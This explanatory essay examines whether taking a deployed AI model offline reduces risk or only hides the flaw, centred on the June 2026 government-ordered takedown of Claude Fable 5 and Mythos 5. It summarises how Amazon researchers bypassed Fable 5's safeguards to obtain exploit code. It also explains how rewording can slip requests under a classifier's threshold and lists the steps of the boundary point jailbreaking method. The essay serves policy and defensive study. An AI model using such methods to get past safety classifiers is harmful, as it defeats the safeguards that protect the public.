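# Does Taking a Deployed AI System Offline Reduce Risk, or Only Hide the Flaw?

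## What a takedown changes and what it leaves in place

When someone reports a serious flaw in an AI system that people already use, the developer or a government can cut off access to it within hours, which is called a takedown. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all customers after an order from the US government. People disagree about whether a takedown lowers the risk or only hides the flaw.

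Critics argue that a takedown without an explanation leaves the flaw in place and hides it from the people who could fix it. Defenders argue that it is reasonable to cut off access quickly, before anyone knows how serious the flaw is. Both arguments depend on what a takedown does to the system behind a chatbot.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of several parts that a developer can change separately. The core is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. The safeguards around the model include safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Requests go to the serving endpoint, an address on the company's servers. Products such as a chat app, a coding tool, or another company's software send their users' requests to that endpoint.

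Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A developer can therefore close a gap in Fable 5's classifiers without changing the model's weights. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also covers both model-level and system-level protections.

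People who report flaws often don't say which part of the system they mean. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it and the location. Most of the reporting forms had a dedicated field only for the model's name.

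### Flaw, exposure, containment and repair

A flaw, which security researchers usually call a vulnerability, is a property of the model or its safeguards that allows harmful behaviour. The typical example in chatbots is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one specific behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of harmful behaviour such as cyberattacks.

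Exposure is people's opportunity to reach and exploit the flaw. Containment limits exposure but leaves the flaw in place. Repair removes the flaw or makes it much harder to exploit.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with ten million users, and a student discovers that pasting a certain paragraph in front of any question makes the chatbot explain how to break into a popular brand of router. Any of those users could use the paragraph until the company closes the endpoint, when exposure through this chatbot falls to zero. But the model's weights are unchanged, and its safety classifier still has the same weakness. If the company reopens the endpoint without fixing anything, the paragraph will work again. In the meantime, the student can try it on other companies' chatbots, and anyone who already got the router instructions still has them.

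O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, draw the same distinction between containment and repair, using the example of a user who gets a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the user's account is containment. If the user has already circulated the design, containment of that incident has failed, though restricting access can still stop others from doing the same. Changing the model so it no longer produces such designs is repair, which they call remediation. This takes longer because the developer has to test that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

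### What each action touches

A full takedown is the bluntest of the available actions. The table sets it beside four others.

| Action | Part it changes | Who can still use the model | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full takedown | Serving endpoint | Nobody outside the developer | Unchanged |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The version behind the endpoint | Everyone, on the older version | Unchanged in the newer version, and possibly present in the older one |
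| Limiting access to vetted users | The list of accounts the endpoint accepts | Approved users | Unchanged, but fewer people can reach it |
| Routing risky requests to a weaker model | The path a request takes after a classifier flags it | Everyone, except for flagged requests | Unchanged, but out of reach when the classifier recognises the attack |
| Adding or retraining a classifier | Safeguards | Everyone, with more refusals | Much harder to exploit, if the classifier catches the attack |

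Rolling back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the flaw. When a developer can't tell whether a rollback would solve the problem, O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking earlier versions offline too. Restricting access to vetted customers can also fail. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company considers keeping access open to its approved customers but decides against it because the attackers are skilled enough to break into those customers' accounts.

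Developers can also combine these actions. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations in late June, before Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. It trained a new classifier for Fable 5 aimed at the reported jailbreak, and requests that the classifier blocks now go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using that technique. However, it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

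A new classifier that stops nearly all prompts of a certain kind repairs the flaw if the flaw is that the safeguards let those prompts through. If the flaw is that the model can write attack code, the classifier only contains it, since the weights haven't changed. The first reading is more useful for a system like Fable 5, because defenders also want the model to find holes in software. Retraining the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model to refuse, steers it away from dangerous answers but does not directly remove its ability to give them.

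Classifiers do have the advantage that a developer can revise them separately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes loosening a classifier that blocked too much. The company rewrote the document that defines allowed and forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data from the document and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version still generally caught harmful biology requests.

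### The 2023 framework and what came after

*Deployment corrections* is now mostly of historical interest, but it set out the graded approach early, when GPT-4 was a current model. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents, and sorted the possible responses into five types:

1. restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only approved ones;
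2. limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
3. restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or ending customers' ability to retrain the model for their own purposes;
4. restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other tools;
5. shutdown, which runs from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying the model, and can include a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it.

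They wanted developers to set the triggers in advance. In their example, evidence that someone has used a model to design a new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the flaw. Even for an event this serious, the response stops short of a full takedown. They advised a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown, because a shutdown breaks the products that other companies have built on the model, and in some industries that could lead to deaths. For such customers they recommended agreeing beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

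The framework's one large gap, stated at the start, is that it covers only models whose developer controls access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and most of the restrictions on the list are then unenforceable.

Later practice filled some of the remaining gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they now set conditions for halting deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Routing individual requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, is also more targeted than the 2023 fallback, which moved whole groups of customers at once.

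A common measure of severity took longer. O'Brien and colleagues wanted thresholds, which require a scale, but as late as June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is uplift, meaning what the flaw gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. The others are how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws.

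### Who learns about the flaw

The effects of disclosing a flaw depend mostly on who is told. The developer can repair the system. A government can warn, coordinate or give orders. Other developers can check whether their own models have the same weakness. Public disclosure lets people take precautions, but it also informs attackers.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes reporting a jailbreak to the developer as difficult. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In his experience, these developers listen but dispute the severity and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Their reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks required researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement and tell no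 outsider without express consent. Anthropic added a route for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model.

Disclosure to governments is partly voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers briefing an agency on a new threat or on early results of internal testing. Under a March 2025 agreement summarised in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, member firms share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, with each other. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default, so outside such arrangements a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to file five reports.

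Coordinated disclosure is software security's standard compromise between secrecy and publication. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can repair it and publishes after an agreed time. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, stresses that the arrangement depends on trust. In a US government survey he cites, 92% of researchers had used some form of it, and those who went public instead often did so after communication with the company broke down.

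Companies usually get 90 days to fix a reported flaw. Under the *90+30 policy* that Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, followed until recently, the details came out 30 days after the fix. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero normally published anyway, which gave the company a reason to hurry. The period is now getting shorter because AI has made flaws faster to find and exploit. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, and that this limit would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for the more severe flaws the company finds in other people's software and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

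Disclosing a flaw makes repair possible, but someone still has to fix it. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source software projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. That gap is wide, even allowing for recent reports and any fixes Anthropic hasn't heard of.

These rules developed around software that runs on users' own machines, where a fix protects only the people who install it. But the developer of a hosted AI system can change a classifier once for everyone, and can also switch the whole system off while working on the change.

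### Online or offline, disclosed or undisclosed

A system can stay up or come down, and the flaw can be known or kept quiet, which gives four combinations.

Every flaw starts out **online and undisclosed**. Attackers can use it only if they find it themselves. Users keep the service but don't know about the risk. The developer can repair the flaw only if someone has reported it privately, as happens during the waiting period of coordinated disclosure. In January 2015, Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defended that waiting period by claiming that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix arrives. Microsoft had an interest in that conclusion, and the claim predates AI tools that find flaws.

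If the system stays **online and the flaw is disclosed**, attackers don't have to search for it. This option also puts the most pressure on the developer and lets other developers check their own systems. Users can in principle protect themselves, but Microsoft complained in 2015 that the vast majority never do. It also complained that Google had just published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before the planned fix.

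**Taking the system offline and disclosing the flaw** leaves attackers with a method but no access to the system it was made for, although they can try it on other systems. The developer can work on a repair with outside help, and other developers know what to look for. Users lose the service, but they know why and can judge whether they need to do anything about their earlier use of it.

People mainly argue about the **offline and undisclosed** combination. Attackers lose this route to the model, but those who already know the method still have it. Other developers have no reason to look for the same weakness. Users, some of whom are defenders, lose the service without learning whether the flaw ever affected them. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* covers an open letter that objected to the harm to defenders three days after the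 June order.

Much depends on whether the developer knows the details of the flaw. A developer that knows them can take the system down, repair it privately and publish later. This is coordinated disclosure without the exposure during repair, but users lose the service in the meantime. Without them, the developer has nothing specific to repair. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the June order came without specific details of the government's concern. The company had to work from verbal evidence and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

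## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday and took both offline that Friday night. The main dates are undisputed, but accounts differ on what each party knew on the Thursday and Friday. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
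| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives an export-control order covering both models |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Both models go offline for all users |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets Mythos 5 return to a list of US organisations |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
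| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### The release

Officials had reason to worry about these models before June. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix holes in their own software. Fable 5 had similar abilities, and Anthropic relied on safeguards to make it fit for public release. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, pointed out in its newsletter *AISN #75* that Fable 5 would be risky if people could easily get past those safeguards, since Anthropic itself thought the model too risky to release without them.

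In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up, because no developer knows how to prevent them all. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate any that did.

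Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A source close to the company gave Axios a weaker account, in which Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The complaint is accurate, but it applies to every other model on the market too.

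Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting for months. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A couple of weeks before the June order, the administration threatened export controls because a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without needing the threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in Fortune magazine, cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that report is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

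### What Amazon found and whom it told

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to anyone in government. Amazon probably told Anthropic first, but the evidence is thin because their account gives no date or source for the notification.

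The government learned of the finding on June 11, when Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

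It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, cites one unnamed source who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

Anthropic knew about the reported flaw by the evening of June 12 at the latest, and so for the whole time that Fable 5 was offline. In its statement that day, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and the report that it believed was behind the order. It did not say who had given it the report or at what hour. Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

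Anthropic said the government had shared its own evidence only verbally. That evidence may have gone beyond Amazon's report. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check the findings and that the agency concluded someone could remove the guardrails. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Any tests between Jassy's call and the order had to fit into about a day, which is enough time to confirm that a jailbreak works but little time to determine its scope.

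### Two accounts of June 12

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. Senior White House officials called the export controls a last resort, according to press accounts that Nolan summarises. Bessent reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public account in a post on X the next day. He wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks said he believed this to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part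 of the post.

People on Anthropic's side describe a much shorter timeline for that Friday. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Another person close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

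The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Both say that officials asked for a withdrawal before they sent any letter, that Anthropic left the models online, and that Amodei argued the jailbreak was minor. The claim that Anthropic had no details should be read narrowly. Its executives told officials that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same things, which they could hardly have argued without knowing what the technique was. They seem to have lacked an explanation of why the government considered it a threat to national security.

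Whether Anthropic refused to fix the model may depend on how long it had to respond. Retraining a classifier and checking that it works takes longer than 90 minutes, so if Anthropic's timing is right, withdrawal was the only request it could have met that afternoon. In that case, Amodei could have declined to pull the model without refusing to repair it. The officials' complaint is stronger if they had been offering a choice between repair and withdrawal since early morning. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

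In a June 18 letter, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic and whether it gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

### What the order required

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

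Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export, called a deemed export, even if it happens inside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted that result. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick back that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

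Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

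An export-control expert said that the department had never used the first power before, according to the security news site teiss. Mayer Brown's lawyers found the fear of foreign military intelligence plausible, given the models' reported capabilities, but knew of no precedent for extending that ground to every foreign person in the world. They also doubted that remote access counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would let the department control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to.

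Amazon's finding does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and shutting down Mythos 5 did nothing to contain that jailbreak. Mythos 5 had been released with fewer safeguards because its users were meant to have the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

The shutdown makes more sense if officials were also worried about who had the underlying model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on a single person familiar with the matter, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, the jailbreak that Anthropic argued about that Friday was only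 one of the government's reasons.

### From the shutdown to the return

When access ended, developers' automated work stopped partway through and companies rushed to switch to rival models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic's older models stayed available. By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from the company were in Washington for talks, but these had stalled by Tuesday.

According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. But both the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more.

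Mythos 5 came back first, although it was less protected than Fable 5. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government could check the organisations on the list, whereas the safety of releasing Fable 5 depended on whether its safeguards would hold against the general public.

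By late June several agencies had cleared Fable 5, but it still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a little under three weeks offline. Anthropic publicly described the reported jailbreak and its repair on the day the controls ended. Until then, customers' main sources of information were the company's brief statement of June 12 and press reports.

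### The safety margin

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic accepts this but calls the finding minor because of the threshold at which it had set its classifiers to block.

Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. Looking for vulnerabilities in a program falls in between, since attackers and defenders both do it. Building a chain of exploits is at the dangerous end. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block dangerous and ambiguous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, it also has them block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

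Suppose, to simplify, that a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), and that real harm begins at 70. A developer that fully trusted the scores would block everything above 70. If the scores were often off by 20 or 30 points, the developer might block everything above 40 instead. A researcher then rewords a request that deserves a 50 so that the classifier gives it a 30, and the model answers it. The safeguard has failed, because it should have blocked the request, but the request is still below the level where real harm begins.

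Anthropic classes Amazon's jailbreak as minor, a category it ranks below narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Its main evidence is that less capable models could produce the same results. Moussouris, who had read the report, agreed that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

According to Fox Business, administration officials made a much bigger claim, that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Part of the disagreement is that Anthropic was describing what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, while the officials were describing what someone could get out of it with the same method. In the example above, the researcher has shown that a 50 can pass as a 30, but only tests on harder tasks can show whether the same wording would also get a 90 past the classifier.

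After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government's tests might contradict this, but outsiders can't check. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that, days after a presidential order on AI testing in early June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

The public evidence better supports Anthropic's reading. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and an outside expert who saw the report agreed with it, although Anthropic had chosen her. However, the safety margin is a convenient argument for a developer, because the company decides both how wide the margin is and whether a jailbreak stayed inside it. The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities, because exploits are closer to the end of the scale that Anthropic itself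 calls harmful.

### The new classifier

The repair was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and notifies the user when it does. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

At a 99% block rate, someone who tried the technique 200 times could expect about two attempts at most to get through, if each attempt had the same chance. The other 198 would leave a trail, and Anthropic monitors Fable 5 for this kind of activity. The bigger limitation is that the figure covers only one technique. An attacker who knows that it no longer works will try a different one, and the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against that.

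The tradeoff is more false alarms during ordinary coding, which is a large part of what people use Fable 5 for. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was. It said it would keep refining the classifier to tell misuse from legitimate work.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is surprising for the old safeguards, since the government had just taken the model offline over a flaw in them. It is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both could be true if the safeguards were stronger than other models' but still too weak for a model this capable. CAISI's test results would be better evidence than either Anthropic's account or the unnamed official's.

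Anthropic's new reporting route for outside researchers uses HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It gives people outside government a way to test the repair, although Anthropic reviews their reports.

### The conditions for the return

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 30 was based on three commitments. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and report malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

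Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work alongside them. When a significant jailbreak is found, the company will investigate quickly, notify the government and give it the new safeguards to test. It also promised computing power for government research and round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels for reporting jailbreaks. The common severity scale it had begun drafting might have shortened the argument on June 12.

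These commitments have Anthropic tell the government about flaws, but they don't oblige the government to show a developer its evidence before ordering another takedown. Anthropic's main complaint in June was that the government had not done so. People familiar with the talks told Axios that a process with clear timelines and transparency standards still needed a lot of work. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned in June that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. The commitments counter this by making openness a condition of keeping a model online.

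Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. He said "They've done what we asked" in a September interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

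## The case that a takedown without disclosure leaves the flaw in place

Critics of undisclosed takedowns reason roughly as follows:

1. The flaw lies in the model or its safeguards, so ending access does not change it.
2. To repair the flaw, the developer has to reproduce it, and for that it needs the details.
3. Developers of similar systems can't check their own products for a flaw they haven't heard about.
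4. Once the system is off, outside researchers can't study it.
5. If a report can lead to a shutdown, researchers and companies may report less.

Some critics conclude that a takedown reduces risk only while it lasts. This is much easier to defend than other critics' conclusion that it reduces no risk at all.

### Premise 1: ending access does not change the flaw

Taking a system offline leaves its flaw in place almost by definition, since closing the endpoint changes neither the weights nor the classifiers. Until Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards, an employee who entered Amazon's prompts would presumably have got the same answers Amazon did.

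A flaw in a model that never comes back does little or no harm, as long as nobody steals the weights. But companies usually want to bring a commercial product back, and Anthropic said on the first night that it was working to restore access. The developer may also use the same model in another product or build the next version on top of it, and the weakness can carry over. So a flaw left in place matters mostly because of what does or doesn't happen between the shutdown and the return.

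### Premise 2: repair needs the details

A developer needs examples of a jailbreak to train a classifier against it. The developer can write many variations of the prompt, label them as requests to block, add similar-looking harmless requests, retrain the classifier, and count how many new variations still get through. Anthropic could report a block rate of over 99% for its new classifier only because it had the technique to test against.

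Gleave writes that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a lack of details is often the main obstacle to a fix. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for reported jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity, and decide what to make public.

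Without the report, a developer can still hire more testers, make its classifiers block more, or search the customer data it has kept for signs of an attack. But it can't tell whether any of this addresses the case that worried the government, and broader blocking also stops harmless requests. If officials then test the new version against a technique they won't describe, the developer learns only whether it passed.

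The June shutdown is a poor example of secrecy blocking a repair, because Anthropic already had what it believed to be the underlying report.

A developer needs the details of a flaw to make a targeted repair, but receiving them doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them or fix the flaw. In October 2025 Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. He included screenshots, one of which showed redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

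### Premise 3: other developers can't check for what they don't know

An attack that works on one AI model often works on others, but the person who finds the flaw may have tested only one product. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that people who report flaws are "not looking across all the vendors" that might share the weakness.

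The best-known proposal for fixing this is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others that grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. According to Carnegie Mellon, the workshop's participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the sharing could work. A coordination centre would tag each report, and companies and agencies would subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports tagged as cybersecurity risks.

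Longpre's group has since built a version of this, the FLARE-AI reporting tool. Someone reporting a flaw answers at least six questions, and the tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The tool suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses who gets the file. One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Its staff can review the report and arrange disclosure to every affected company.

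The evidence for the problem is fairly good. Longpre and colleagues, who consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for their survey, found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

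There is much less evidence for the solution. When the tool came out in July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and the team left it to future work to measure the tool's effect on reporting and repair. This survey doesn't test whether shared reports get flaws fixed sooner, though that is plausible.

Sharing is also risky because each extra recipient could leak the technique. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of flaw reports would be a target for attackers. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained that its draft severity scale accounts for this risk. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for how easily an attacker could get hold of it, while a public one gets the full score.

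Telling the security teams of five companies about a jailbreak is very different from publishing it. When a model with hundreds of millions of users disappears overnight because of a jailbreak, attackers learn that some jailbreak works, and other developers learn no more than that. In June, developers were in this position for about three days, until Katie Moussouris described the technique on Monday, June 15, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Any developer could then try it on its own models.

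### Premise 4: outside researchers lose the system

Researchers often lose access to models because companies retire them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used a model that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic runs on its own servers. By June 2026 the companies had shut down at least one of the models used in 34% of those papers. For 1,348 papers they had shut down every such model, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

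Medicine has the same problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted each use of a model in biomedical abstracts. In about 42% of these uses, the company had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

Saved records help only up to a point after a model goes offline. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured fifteen models in late May and early June, and by mid-August ten were no longer available. The saved raw outputs were enough to show that one of the paper's claims about a whole family of models was wrong, but not whether the failed runs were the fault of the model, the provider or the paper's own software. Similarly, transcripts of a jailbreak prove that it worked on a certain day, but nobody can use them to check whether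 a reworded version works too or whether a repair holds.

These are ordinary retirements, most of them permanent, while Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. They show how much research depends on a live model, but are little help in estimating the harm from a short takedown.

Live access matters even more for finding jailbreaks. CNAS describes a method that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed in February 2026, called boundary point jailbreaking. It works even for people who can't see inside the model:

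1. The tester starts with a batch of harmful prompts, all of which the model refuses.
2. The tester adds random distortions to the text until some of the prompts get through. The share that gets through is the score.
3. The tester puts a piece of attack text in front of the prompts and keeps changing it to raise the score, while gradually removing the distortions.
4. At the end the prompts read normally, and the attack text gets the batch past the safeguards.

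Each step needs new answers from the model. If, say, 10 of 100 distorted prompts get through with one attack text and 14 with another, the tester keeps the second text and tries again. Closing the endpoint stops this testing, but it also stops attackers who use the same method, which critics of takedowns tend to leave out.

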